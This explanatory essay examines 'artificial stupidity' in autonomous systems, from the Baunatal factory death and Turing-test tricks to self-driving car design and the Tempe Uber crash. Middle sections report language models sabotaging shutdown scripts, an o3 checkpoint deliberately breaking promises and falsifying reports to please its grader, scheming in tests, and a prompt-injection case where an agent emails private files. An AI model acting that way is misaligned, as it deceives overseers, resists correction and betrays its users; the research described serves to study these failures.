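# Artificial stupidity in autonomous systems

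## What artificial stupidity means

In writing about machine safety, artificial stupidity is harm that a machine causes without aiming to. The machine may apply a rule to a case the rule wasn't written for, raise a score that leaves out something people care about, or mistake one thing for another. The term is informal, and programmers and game designers also use it to mean quite different things. Artificial stupidity matters most in autonomous systems, which are machines or programs that choose and carry out actions without a person approving each one, because nobody is there to stop a mistake before it takes effect.

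On 29 June 2015 a robot at a Volkswagen plant in Baunatal, Germany, gripped a 22-year-old contractor and crushed him against a metal plate. He later died in hospital. DW's *Volkswagen* (2015) reported that he belonged to a team setting the robot up, and that such robots normally handle car parts in a confined area. The Independent's *Worker killed by robot at Volkswagen car factory* said he was reportedly inside the safety cage. Max Tegmark, an MIT physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, a group concerned with AI risks, called the death "an example of a machine being stupid". He said the robot had done nothing mean and was "treating a person like a piece of metal". Quentin Hardy of The New York Times quoted him in an article that TimesLIVE reprinted as *The real threat computers pose is artificial stupidity, not intelligence*.

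"Stupid" is an odd word for a robot, because people usually apply it to someone who could have known better. If the robot had no means of telling a man from a car part, it didn't misjudge anything. Volkswagen's spokesman said that human error was probably to blame, and prosecutors were still considering whether to charge anyone, and if so whom. The legal scholar Ryan Calo told Margarita Noriega that robot-related accidents already killed about one person a year in the United States alone. An article in The Conversation objected to the headline "robot kills worker". It argued that a robot can kill only as a hurricane or a car can, and that even a bad program or a faulty circuit would come down to human error, so blaming the robot risks letting its designers and owners off. The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, lists the entity as human and the intent as unintentional,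 but it also files the death under "lack of capability or robustness".

French has two words where English mostly uses one. In *Some thoughts about artificial stupidity and artificial dumbness*, Lieber, Mailly and colleagues (2023) explain that *bête* describes someone who fails to draw any conclusion, while *stupide* describes someone who draws a wrong one when the right one was easy. A robot that cannot detect people is *bête*, and fixing it requires adding a sensor or a rule. A car whose software mistakes a pedestrian for a drifting plastic bag is *stupide*, and its software needs to interpret its existing sensor data better.

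Lieber and colleagues also hold that an agent is stupid if it persists in its errors despite continuing good reasons in its surroundings to stop, not if it merely gives one wrong answer. They argue that machines are prone to this because many have little contact with their surroundings, and because a machine repeats the same operation, including any mistakes, quickly and without tiring. People probably find Baunatal stupid for a similar reason, since a human worker would have let go.

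### Three uses of the phrase

The oldest idea behind the phrase is that a machine might make mistakes on purpose. In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed an imitation game, now known as the Turing test, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. One objection was that the interrogator could expose the machine by setting a few sums, since it would get them all right. Turing (1950) replied that a machine programmed for the game "would deliberately introduce mistakes" to confuse the interrogator. The phrase was in print by 1989, in the second half of the title of Liebowitz's *If there is artificial intelligence?* (1989), an article in a computing bulletin.

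Programs used deliberate error in the Loebner Prize, an annual contest based on Turing's test. At the first contest, in Boston on 8 November 1991, ten judges typed to six programs and two people. Joseph Weintraub's program won, and five judges ranked it as human. *Learning to Play* (2026) credits the win to techniques such as imitating human typing errors. Shieber, who had served as a referee, gave more weight in *Lessons from a Restricted Turing Test* (1994) to Weintraub's chosen topic, "whimsical conversation", because judges could take the program's nonsense for whimsy. The contest also bore out the worry about looking too good. Three judges mistook one of the human participants for a computer, at least one of them because the participant knew too much about Shakespeare.

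Later programs refined the trick of making deliberate mistakes to seem human. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (Trazzi and Yampolskiy, 2018) reports that Eugene Goostman, a chatbot that posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian with poor English, convinced 33% of its judges that it was human. The paper adds that the media call such mistakes artificial stupidity. Game designers also use deliberate mistakes, because a computer opponent with perfect aim is no fun. The designer Lars Lidén advised making enemies miss their first shot, which warns the player where the attack is coming from without doing any damage.

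Game designers also use the phrase for errors that nobody wants. In *What is Game AI?*, Dill (2013) describes artificial stupidity, such as a character walking into a wall or ignoring a player who is shooting at it, as the one thing to avoid at all costs. Dill judges an action by how it looks. He notes that people change their minds all the time, but when a game character does so, players tend to see a faulty algorithm.

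Trazzi and Yampolskiy wanted to use deliberate error as a safety measure. They call an AI artificially stupid at a task when its makers purposely limit it to match human ability. They worried that artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, might surpass people so far that they lose control of it. They proposed capping its memory, processing speed and computing power, and perhaps copying some human biases into it. They considered more than 10 gigabytes of storage unsafe because the machine could then keep a permanent copy of Wikipedia. In *Artificial Stupidity*, a shorter version, Trazzi and Yampolskiy (2020) concede that a cap on hardware alone guarantees little, because a machine held to fewer operations per second than a brain might still use them far more efficiently.

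In the sense that most concerns safety engineers, the stupidity is real rather than a disguise or a precaution. Hardy's article described it as a program "rapidly overdoing a single task, with no context", and gave the standard example of a machine that makes paper clips until the world is drowning in them. Reason's *How Artificial Stupidity Can Kill Us All* described this as a worry about over-optimized programs. Several months earlier, the computer scientist J. Mark Bishop (2014), of Goldsmiths, University of London, had published *Fear artificial stupidity, not artificial intelligence* in New Scientist. He was answering Stephen Hawking, who had warned in a television interview on 2 December 2014 that AI could supersede humanity. Bishop doubted that computers would ever replicate all of human thought, and was concerned instead about autonomous weapons. He warned that two poorly designed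 systems facing each other could quickly escalate a dangerous situation into a catastrophe, and wrote that such systems "can exhibit genuine artificial stupidity".

The phrase has since appeared in research on self-driving cars, but without a definition. *Designing AI for Explainability and Verifiability* (Umbrello and Yampolskiy, 2021) proposes a way of building human values into such cars. Its subtitle includes the words "to Avoid Artificial Stupidity in Autonomous Vehicles", but the phrase never appears in the text. Umbrello and Yampolskiy evidently have harmful failure in mind, since their leading example is a car that swerves onto the sidewalk and kills a pedestrian, after which its designers cannot work out why. Yampolskiy had recommended artificial stupidity in a 2018 paper, but in a different sense, so a reader who knows only one of the two papers could easily misread the other.

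### A working definition

Artificial stupidity, in the sense of harmful failure, is harm that a machine causes without aiming to, through a fault in its rules, its objective or its reading of the situation. This definition is inferred from how the term is used. The idea of harm without malice comes from Tegmark's and Bishop's remarks, and the idea of a faulty objective comes from the paper clip example. None of these sources gives a formal definition, and other writers could reasonably define the term differently.

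"Fault" here means what Turing called an error of conclusion, in which a machine runs as built but still produces something false. He distinguished this from an error of functioning, in which a mechanical or electrical defect makes a machine behave differently from how its designers intended. A car that crashes because a brake line bursts has suffered an error of functioning, which is not artificial stupidity. A car that crashes with every part working, because its software predicted that a pedestrian would stand still, is a case of artificial stupidity. A single crash is enough to meet this definition, which makes it looser than the one Lieber and colleagues prefer, which requires persistence.

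The Baunatal case is borderline. Tegmark's word fits if the robot's program took no account of a person inside the cage, because its rules then left out a situation. If a colleague started the robot by mistake while the contractor was within reach, the fault lay mainly with people and their procedures. Both may be true, and the early reports do not settle the question.

### One decision of a self-driving car

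Rules, objectives and interpretations of a situation are in different parts of a machine. Suppose a self-driving car is travelling down a city street at 40 kilometres an hour (about 11 metres a second) when a person steps out from between parked cars 30 metres ahead. In the traditional design, the car's software responds in five stages.

*Perception* comes first. Cameras record images, radar measures distance and speed, and lidar times the reflections of laser pulses to map surrounding surfaces. Software combines these measurements into objects with positions, such as something narrow and upright, 30 metres away, moving left at walking pace. *Classification* then gives each object a label. A learned model, which is a program trained on examples instead of given written instructions, usually does this. It might give an object scores of 0.6 for pedestrian, 0.3 for cyclist and 0.1 for windblown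 litter. A written rule can then be applied to the scores, for instance to treat anything that scores above 0.3 for pedestrian as a pedestrian.

*Prediction* estimates where the object will be over the next few seconds. It can use another learned model or a rule as simple as "objects keep their present speed and direction". The estimate often depends on the label, since pedestrians, unlike mailboxes, cross streets.

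*Planning* is the choice proper. The software generates many possible paths and speeds, and throws out those that break fixed rules, such as one against driving onto the sidewalk. It scores the rest with an objective, the quantity that engineers build or train a system to increase. Planners often use a cost instead, which is an objective with its sign reversed:

cost = *a* × collision risk + *b* × harshness of braking + *c* × delay

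The planner picks the path with the lowest total. Engineers set the weights *a*, *b* and *c* directly or through a training process, and anything without a term in the sum has no effect on the choice unless a fixed rule protects it. In reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error, the objective is called the reward function. *Control*, the last stage, turns the chosen path into brake pressure and steering angle, and corrects both many times a second.

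Small faults early in this chain can become large ones by the end of it. If half a second passes between the decision to brake and the brakes taking effect, the car travels 5.6 metres in that time. Braking comfortably, at 3 metres per second squared, takes another 20.6 metres (the square of the speed divided by twice the deceleration), so the car stops after about 26 metres, just short of the person. If the planner waits for a firm label and the label arrives one second late, the car must brake at about 4.6 metres per second squared, which will throw its passengers forward. With a delay of two seconds, no ordinary car could stop in time. This can happen even though no component has failed and the planner has made a sensible choice from the information it received.

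A system's decision logic is whatever turns its inputs into a choice of action, and it can mix written rules with learned models in any proportion. Umbrello and Yampolskiy place an autonomous car's choices in what they call decision matrix algorithms, which rank the elements of the data by their significance. The car accelerates, brakes or swerves according to that ranking, which depends on what the car has recognised and how it predicts things will move. Other designs merge several or all of these stages into one neural network that turns camera images into a driving path, which leaves engineers no separate classifier to inspect.

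Learned decision logic is one source of opacity, which means that people cannot tell why a system chose as it did. An engineer can read a written rule, but a trained network's decision logic consists of millions or billions of numbers, none of which alone means "brake for pedestrians". Opacity does harm indirectly, by making faults harder to find before an accident and harder to trace afterwards, as in Umbrello and Yampolskiy's example of the car on the sidewalk.

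Calling something a fault also requires a specification, which is a statement of what the system should do. It can be written as words, rules, code or a numerical objective. The cost formula above is part of one. The specification gap is the difference between what people wanted and what they specified. Turing gave a small example in the same 1950 paper. Under a simple traffic rule, a driver stops at a red light and goes at a green one, but the rule doesn't cover what to do if both light up at once.

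Makers of automated vehicles can narrow the problem by restricting the conditions in which a vehicle drives, such as roads, speeds and weather. These conditions are called its operational design domain, which might be mapped city streets below 60 kilometres an hour without snow. The specification then does not need to cover driving on snow, but the car must still be able to perceive snow and stop driving in it.

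Software agents built on language models act through text. A language model is a neural network that developers train on large amounts of writing to continue whatever text it receives, then train to follow instructions. In an agent, an ordinary program runs the model in a loop, giving it the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of tools, such as searching the web, editing files or sending e-mail. The model's output names a tool and what to do with it. The program carries out the action, adds the result to the text and calls the model again, until the model's output marks the task as finished. The agent's rules are in the standing instructions and in the program's checks on what the agent may access or change. The objective shaped the model during training. The agent's information about its situation comes largely from the text its tools return, so an agent asked to free up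 disk space can delete the only copy of someone's photographs because the folder was called "temp". Much of an agent's specification is whatever the user typed, and a general-purpose agent has nothing as definite as an operational design domain, since users can ask it for almost anything.

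## How stupidity differs from malice in a machine

Malice in a machine means seeking harm, either as an end or as a means to something else. Seeking in this sense requires no feelings. A system seeks an outcome, as a chess program seeks checkmate, if it picks actions because they lead to that outcome and would pick different ones if they stopped doing so.

The definition of malice includes harm used as a means because formal accounts of intention treat means like ends. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) defines intention for AI systems and counts an outcome as intended if it is instrumental in achieving the agent's goal, but not if it is an accidental side effect. Intention also depends on the agent's beliefs, which for a machine means the information it uses to choose. A robot that pushes a box off a ledge did not intend to hit the person below if its software did not register anyone there.

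Malice under this definition does not require spite, although most people associate the two. A machine that kills a guard to get through a door is malicious even if nothing in it resembles hatred of guards. This is slightly broader than ordinary usage, but the guard is in the same danger whether or not the machine hates guards.

The economic historian Carlo M. Cipolla, in his satirical essay *The Basic Laws of Human Stupidity*, defined stupidity by its outcome. A stupid person causes losses to others while gaining nothing, and perhaps losing too. An intelligent person benefits both themselves and others, a helpless person benefits others at their own expense, and a bandit gains at the expense of others. Cipolla thought stupid people more dangerous than bandits, partly because bandits want something and are therefore predictable.

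Applying Cipolla's scheme to a machine requires deciding what counts as a gain for the machine. The obvious answer is a higher score on its objective. The robot at Baunatal gained nothing by crushing the contractor, so it counts as stupid. But a program that recommends distressing videos because they keep people watching does raise its score, so the scheme classes it as a bandit even if its data contain no trace of anyone's distress, which seems wrong.

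A definition by aim works better for the video program. It counts a machine's harm as stupid if the machine doesn't seek the harm and nothing in the process behind its choice registers it. This is narrower than the working definition of artificial stupidity given earlier. For example, a machine may predict a harm it has no use for and go ahead because its objective gives the harm no weight. The working definition includes this case because the objective is at fault, while the definition by aim excludes it because the machine registered the harm.

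### Three tests

One way to tell whether a machine seeks a harm is to remove the harm and see whether its choice changes. If a car part had been where the contractor stood, the Baunatal robot would presumably have gripped and pushed just the same, so his injury gave it no reason to act. A machine that sought the injury would have stopped or gone looking for him. The direction of the change matters, because a machine that avoids harm also responds to it. A self-driving car that brakes for a pedestrian will drive on once the pedestrian has gone.

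Investigators can also examine the machine's logs, written reasoning or internal activity to check whether it represents the harm. They can run it repeatedly from the same starting point to see whether the same harm recurs, but the result does not by itself show whether the machine aimed at the harm. The Baunatal robot would probably have done the same thing every time without aiming to hurt anyone, and a good poker player bluffs at random while trying to win.

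*An Investigation of Model Coherence* (Graham, Barsheshat et al., 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave language models a series of problems and told them to allow themselves to be shut down. The models often sabotaged the shutdown script, which looks like self-preservation. But when other researchers clarified in the instructions that shutdown took priority over finishing the problems, the resistance largely disappeared. A model determined to stay switched on would have had no reason to respond to the clarification.

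The paper clip maximiser is harder to classify because people use the name for two different machines. One is the program from Hardy's article, which doesn't register that anyone lives in the world it fills. It is stupid under the definition based on aim. The other is capable enough to model people in detail. If it builds a factory on top of a town, it does not overlook the deaths, because it predicted them, but it does not seek them either, because it would have built the factory even if the town had not been there. If the townspeople plan to switch it off and it kills them to prevent that, the deaths are a means to an end, and the machine is malicious under the definition above.

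A machine that competently pursues a wrong goal is neither stupid nor malicious, because "stupid" suggests that it is bad at what it does and "malicious" suggests that harm is its purpose. It harms people as a by-product when they are merely in the way and on purpose when they try to interfere, but its goal and skill are the same in both cases. Under Cipolla's scheme, it would be a bandit of the worse sort, one whose gains are smaller than the losses it inflicts.

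### Models that learned to side with their grader

Researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, have applied a version of the first test to real models. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) examines four checkpoints of OpenAI's o3, which are copies saved at successive stages of a reinforcement learning run. The run aimed to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. In such a run, an automatic grader scores the model's output, and the model may learn to pursue the grader's approval instead of what its users or developers want. The two goals produce the same behaviour as long as the grader rewards what they want.

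The researchers gave the grader and OpenAI's leadership conflicting preferences because, in early trials that described only one party's preference, models inferred that the other parties shared it. They trained two copies of each checkpoint on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded a certain coding style, such as single quotation marks, and OpenAI's leadership wanted the opposite. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. Both copies then did the same programming tasks. If a model follows the grader, its two copies should write code differently, because each has learned that the grader rewards a different style.

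Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later checkpoints sided with the grader more than earlier ones. Their choices changed comparatively little in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as users against a fictional EU law. The researchers also tested the method on models whose leanings they knew in advance. It worked well on a model that another group had trained to cheat on coding tests, which showed an average gap of 86 percentage points in the grader's favour, compared with 33 for the original model. It worked less well on a model trained to please users, which leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four sets of tasks.

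Quotation marks are harmless, so Højmark and colleagues also tested whether the model would keep a promise. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool that it needed to finish its task. The late checkpoint broke the promise 87% of the time when its documents described the grader as rewarding finished tasks, and 9% of the time when they described it as rewarding honesty. The figures for an early checkpoint were 40% and 24%. A similar gap appeared in a task that gave the model an incentive to falsify regulatory reports.

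The late checkpoint deceived the supervisor deliberately, but as a means to reward rather than as an end in itself, and it mostly stopped once it had learned that the grader rewarded honesty. In one transcript, which the researchers selected as a striking example, the model's reasoning reads: "This is explicit deception: a broken promise with the supervisor." It then made the promise and broke it. Of the cases so far, this is the closest to malice that anyone has observed in a real system. It also fits Cipolla's remark about bandits, because the researchers could largely predict the model's behavior from what it had learned about the reward.

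The harm was small, the setting was artificial, and a checkpoint without safety training is not a finished product. The method also can't distinguish a model that pursues the grader's approval for its own sake from one that does so to protect another aim, such as avoiding modification. The model's written reasoning won't always reveal its motive either. Højmark and colleagues cite a monitor of the internal activity of Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, that detected signs of grader awareness in about 5% of sampled training episodes, even where the prompt never mentioned grading and the model wrote nothing about it.

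### The argument that stupidity is the real danger

About a decade earlier, several computer scientists had argued that machine malice was a distraction. Hardy's New York Times article of 2015 gave a short version, and Alan Bundy of Edinburgh gave a fuller one in 2017, in Communications of the ACM's *Smart Machines Are Not a Threat to Humanity*. Put together, their argument runs roughly like this:

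- Machines are not conscious and have no aims of their own, so they won't turn on people.
- Each machine is very good at one narrow thing and useless at everything else.
- People see it excel at that one thing and trust it with others.
- A fast machine acting alone can do great damage before anyone notices the mistake.
- Stupid machines are therefore the real danger, and fear of clever ones draws attention away from them.

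Oren Etzioni, then chief executive of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told Hardy that doomsday scenarios confuse the science with "remote philosophical problems about the mind and consciousness". He added that anyone who learned to write software would see how literal-minded computers are.

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, appears in the same article and is sometimes taken to be on the same side. In remarks reprinted by TimesLIVE, he agreed that a chess computer "still doesn't yearn to capture a queen", but it captures the queen anyway. Russell said that the paper clip program lacks "a background value structure", and that people are wrong to think a machine must be conscious to be a threat. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists made much the same objection to the writer Michael Shermer. Etzioni's own point about literal-mindedness arguably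 helps Russell, who was worried about a literal-minded machine with an incomplete objective.

Recent findings also cast doubt on the claim that machines have no aims of their own, though none of the behaviour observed requires consciousness. Højmark and colleagues found a model that broke promises to please its grader, which nobody had asked it to do. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) reports that several leading models behaved in controlled tests in ways consistent with scheming, which means pretending to share people's goals while secretly pursuing others.

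Bundy spent the most space defending the premise that AI systems are narrow. He listed four celebrated systems that each did one thing: the chess computer Deep Blue, the self-driving car Tartan Racing, the quiz program Watson and the Go program AlphaGo. Deep Blue could not even move the pieces on a physical board. Hardy added that a DeepMind program had mastered simple video games without carrying anything from one game to the next, and that machines able to transfer learning between games were at best a research project. In the magazine's letters page, Myriam Abramson wrote that four narrowly designed systems proved little about the field. Bundy answered that she was doing what he had warned against, extrapolating from spectacular success in one area to success in general.

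That answer was reasonable in 2017, but its premise is false in 2026 because a single language model can answer hard science questions, repair software and discuss ethics, and it learned much of this from one large body of text. Bundy's forecast that the areas of dumbness would shrink without disappearing has held up better.

The premises about trust and speed don't depend on a machine being narrow, and they still look sound. Bundy's best example is the Strategic Defense Initiative, the 1983 American plan to shoot down Soviet missiles from space. The lasers would have had to fire within seconds of a launch, too soon for a person to check the alarm. Earlier warning systems had mistaken a moonrise and a flock of geese for an attack, but people had been there to stop a retaliation. Bundy and other computer scientists argued that the plan's most likely result was a false alarm that would start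 the war the plan was meant to prevent. A broad model may make misplaced trust worse, because its fluent answers on almost every subject give users little warning of where it will fail.

So the argument is still a good reason to worry about stupid machines, but no longer a reason to ignore the goals of capable ones.

### Measuring whether failures are random or consistent

In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how often capable models fail by pursuing the wrong goal and how often they fail by doing something that makes no sense under any goal. Most of them worked at Anthropic or in its fellowship programme. They were following up a 2023 blog post, *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment*, in which one of them, Jascha Sohl-Dickstein, suggested that cleverer entities tend to be less coherent, and that a superhuman machine might therefore be as inconsistent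 and self-undermining as people are.

They gave each model the same question at least 30 times and split its errors into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Bias is how far the model's average answer is from the right one. Variance is how widely its answers scatter around that average. The share of the error that comes from variance, called error-incoherence, runs from 0, where every failure is the same, to 1, where failures have no consistent direction.

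Suppose a delivery robot should stop at a line, and its makers run it ten times. Four different robots might produce these results, with distances in metres and errors in square metres:

| Where the robot stops in ten runs | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 m past the line every time | 9 | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| 3 m past five times, 3 m short five times | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
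| 1 m past five times, 5 m past five times | 9 | 4 | 13 | 0.31 |
| 1 cm past five times, 1 cm short five times | 0 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 1 |

The top two robots are equally inaccurate, but the first needs recalibrating, and someone needs to find out what is disturbing the second.

Hägele and colleagues tested Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and several sizes of Alibaba's Qwen3, all current in mid-2025. The tasks were multiple-choice questions on science (GPQA) and general knowledge (MMLU), software repairs (SWE-bench), and questions about AI risk, such as how the model would respond to being disconnected. They applied the same split to the probabilities a model gave each multiple-choice option and, for software, to the list of tests each repair passed or failed.

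The paper's firmest result is that, in every setting, error-incoherence was higher on questions where the models wrote more reasoning or took more actions. Harder questions usually lead to longer reasoning, so the researchers also compared runs on the same question. Runs with more reasoning than the median were much more incoherent than shorter ones, although about equally accurate. Configuring the models to reason for longer, however, slightly reduced incoherence in all of them except Sonnet 4.

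Model size had mixed effects. Larger Qwen3 models were more accurate throughout. Their remaining errors were also more consistent on easy MMLU questions, but on the hardest questions error-incoherence stayed level or rose, though the data were noisy. The team also trained small models to imitate a program that searches step by step for the lowest point of a mathematical function. As those models grew, bias fell much faster than variance, so they seemed to learn what to aim for sooner than they learned to reach it reliably.

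Hägele and colleagues concluded that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than like the steady pursuit of a goal nobody trained for. In their blog post, they imagined an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down.

### Objections to the study

Much of the criticism was about the word "incoherence", which the original version used without the qualifier "error". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent has parts that work against each other. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, a long online critique, pointed out that the study instead measures variance relative to bias. A model with a tiny variance and an even tinier bias therefore counts as almost wholly incoherent, like the robot in the bottom row of the table, which is the best of the four. A broken model that gives the same answer to everything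 counts as perfectly coherent. The critique reminded one reader of a 1976 essay, "Artificial Intelligence meets Natural Stupidity", which described how researchers name something in a program after a human trait and then announce discoveries about the trait.

One of the study's authors agreed with some of this, replying that "cross-sample error-consistency" would have been a more precise name and that parts of the text had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially for superintelligence. The team then changed "incoherence" to "error-incoherence" in the abstract, and "our results are evidence" to "our results are a piece of evidence" in the blog post, but kept the forecast of industrial accidents.

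The critique also objected that the study assumes no system hides its aims. An author later replied that a system that did so would show up as bias, because it would keep producing the same unwanted outcome. That is true if the system misbehaves while someone is measuring, but one that behaves well only during tests would add nothing to the measured bias. The promise-breaking experiment suggests that training can push models toward this behavior.

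The critique argued that in most of the experiments, larger models' errors were either more consistent than smaller models' or no different. The study's team replied that two of their three kinds of evidence showed the reverse. But those two were the small imitation models and a survey in which people ranked animals, organisations and machines by intelligence and coherence, so the evidence for real language models is mixed at best. Graham and colleagues reanalysed the study's raw data and found that most conventional measures of consistency showed the opposite trend. Simple arithmetic may explain part of the disagreement. If a software repair has to pass a single test, error-incoherence always equals the pass rate. An agent that passes nine runs out of ten has an error of 0.1, of which 0.09 is variance, so its error-incoherence is 0.09 divided by 0.1, or 0.9. An agent that passes once in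 ten runs scores 0.1, so the measure rates it as more coherent, though few people would agree.

Shen and Yao (2026), in *Not All Test-Time Compute Is Evidence*, also found many consistent errors. They asked models each question 20 times and looked at the questions on which the most common answer was wrong. The wrong answers were often concentrated on a single option, especially in larger models and those built for reasoning. This shows that plenty of failures in capable models are systematic, but it doesn't refute Hägele and colleagues, because selecting questions with a wrong majority favours consistent errors from the start.

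Question difficulty is a more serious problem for the finding that answers scatter more across longer runs. Comparing runs on the same question deals with some of it, but on some questions a long argument can make more of the options look plausible than a short one can. Longer runs would then scatter more because of the question, whichever model was answering. *Latent Coherence* (2026) faced a similar problem in testing whether a model's probability estimates were consistent with one another. The two most coherent models reasoned the least, but hard items may both lengthen reasoning and reduce coherence. When a change of wording led to more reasoning on the same item, coherence showed no clear change in any model.

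Graham and colleagues note that even a coherent model may vary between runs because a question is ambiguous or because the model has no preference between the options. They wrote 175 questions meant to exclude both causes, asked each one 20 times, and counted how many incompatible positions a model took. Leading models averaged the equivalent of 1.06 positions per question. Models with extra training on one narrow bad habit, such as writing insecure code, averaged far more. The questions were short and clear, so the result is weak evidence about long tasks, where Hägele and colleagues found the most variation.

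A single number for variance combines failures with different causes. An agent may lose track of a warning it read thousands of words earlier. It may never look for a fact that one more search would have found. Or it may have all the information it needs but weigh it badly. Experimenters could distinguish these causes by repeating the warning just before the decision, or by giving the agent an easy way to ask a question. If neither changes the outcome, the agent probably weighed the information badly.

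The study by Hägele and colleagues is fair evidence that long, hard tasks produce scattered errors, but weak evidence about aims. Its tasks had right answers, and the researchers believed that training had pointed the models toward them. They warned that bias could dominate where the training objective is poor. Their results are compatible with those of Højmark and colleagues, who studied one such case, a conflict between a grader and the developers, and found that behaviour followed the grader.

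### What the difference changes

Averaging is a fairly easy way to reduce scattered failures. When Hägele and colleagues averaged the answers from repeated runs of o4-mini, variance fell in proportion to the number of answers they combined, but bias did not change. Averaging can't restore a file that an agent has already deleted, so for actions in the world, a check before each irreversible step is more useful.

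Fixing consistent stupidity requires repairing the sensor, the rule or the objective. Shen and Yao show mathematically that running a model more times can make things worse. If it is more likely to give a particular wrong answer than the right one, taking more votes from it makes the wrong result more certain. They got better answers by consulting different models when the first model's early and final answers disagreed. Bundy proposed that a system should have a model of its own limits and warn users when they ask it to exceed those limits.

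Punishing bad acts and running safety tests both do little about a model that acts on what it expects the grader to reward. Punishment may only teach it what the grader checks, and it may score well on safety tests by giving the answers it expects them to reward. Højmark and colleagues therefore recommend auditing models during training as well as after release. Stupid machines are easier to test in this one respect. A robot that can't detect people will fail with a test dummy just as it fails on the factory floor, although the testers have to think of using a dummy.

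Lawyers distinguish stupidity from malice slightly differently. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) gathers the conditions that a legal definition of intent should meet. The agent's action must cause the result, and the agent must have foreseen it. An agent that intends an end also intends the means necessary to reach it. Side effects that were extremely likely count as intended too, even if nobody wanted them, which lawyers call oblique intent. A paper clip machine that predicted the deaths of the townspeople would meet that standard without seeking their deaths. The Baunatal robot would not, because it foresaw nothing. In such cases, blame depends on what the machine's designers, owners and operators foresaw or should have foreseen.

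A single event can also involve a malicious person and a stupid machine. Suppose someone hides an instruction in a web page, and an agent that reads the page e-mails its user's private files to a stranger. The agent has mistaken a stranger's text for its user's wishes, which is stupidity. The person who wrote the instruction foresaw the result and used the agent to bring it about, so they intended it. Cipolla warned against using stupid people in one's schemes because nobody can predict what they will do. A machine with a consistent fault is easier to use, because an attacker can practise on one copy and expect the others to respond in the same way. Catching the attacker doesn't fix the fault, so another attacker can exploit it. The developer may also have been negligent in releasing an agent with a weakness they knew about.

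## Rules that leave a situation out

Attackers can exploit a consistent fault, but most such faults do harm without any attacker. The machine follows its specification, and the specification doesn't fit the situation. In *Mind the Gaps*, Burton, Habli and colleagues (2019) call the gap between what people intend and what they specify the "semantic gap". They say it arises because people's intentions are implicit, ambiguous and broader than any explicit specification. For example, a passenger wants a car to be careful near people, but an engineer has to write down how near, at what speed, and what counts as a person.

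Burton and colleagues trace the gap to three causes. The surroundings of an autonomous system are too varied and changeable for anyone to describe completely. The system is also complicated, and may change as it learns. And people give it decisions that used to require human judgement, so someone has to specify what a driver knew without being told. All three causes apply to a driverless car in a city, and because no driver can take over, its specification must even cover situations in which no action is safe.

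Burton and colleagues argue that machine learning only moves this difficulty. A model can learn from examples what nobody can write as a rule, but someone must then show that the learned behaviour matches the intention. In their example, a model scores an object in one video frame as 83% likely to be a pedestrian. In the next frame, which looks the same to a human eye, it scores the object as 26% likely to be a person and 67% likely to be a road sign. Any written rule that uses the label has to handle such changes from one frame to the next.

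A specification can fail because it leaves out a case. In 2023, Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, recalled software that could, in rare circumstances, mispredict the movement of articulated vehicles, such as buses that bend in the middle, according to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report*. A specification can also fail because a fallback, the rule for what to do when something goes wrong, starts in the wrong situation. For example, sending a lift to the ground floor when the fire alarm sounds is sensible unless the fire is on that floor.

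Rules can also conflict, as they do for Turing's driver who faces a red and a green light at once. Real conflicts are usually less obvious. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, investigated Cruise's cars both for braking too hard and for coming to a standstill in traffic, and noted that either can increase the risk of a crash. A rule that makes a car quicker to brake for a possible hazard will also make it brake more often when it doesn't need to.

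### The crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. The road was dry and lit by streetlights, but had no crosswalk at that point. The car was a Volvo SUV that Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted with its own driving software, and it recorded no sensor or system failures on the trip. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, reconstructed the last seconds from Uber's data in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

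| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Software's label for her | Predicted path | Car's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | None | None |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Other | Static | None |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Static | None |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Along the next lane | None |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between static and along the next lane | None |
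| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Static | None |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Along the next lane | None |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Other | Static, partly in the car's lane | Plans to steer around her on the right |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Detects an emergency and begins a one-second wait |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | In the car's lane | Sounds an alert and plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | | Operator takes the wheel |

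The radar detected the woman from about 350 feet (107 metres) away, more than enough distance for a car at that speed to stop. The software then tracked her until the crash but never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross.

To predict an object's path, the software combined its label with its tracking history, the record of where it had been. The label determined the object's assumed goal, such as following the lane for a vehicle in a traffic lane. When the label changed, the software discarded the history and treated the object as new. The NTSB gives no reason for this rule, but it may have been meant to keep the history of one object from being applied to another. If what looked like a parked van turns out to be a cyclist in front of a van, the van's history would make the cyclist seem stationary. The rule does little harm when labels seldom change, but the pedestrian's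 label changed repeatedly, and nearly every time the software went back to assuming that she was standing still.

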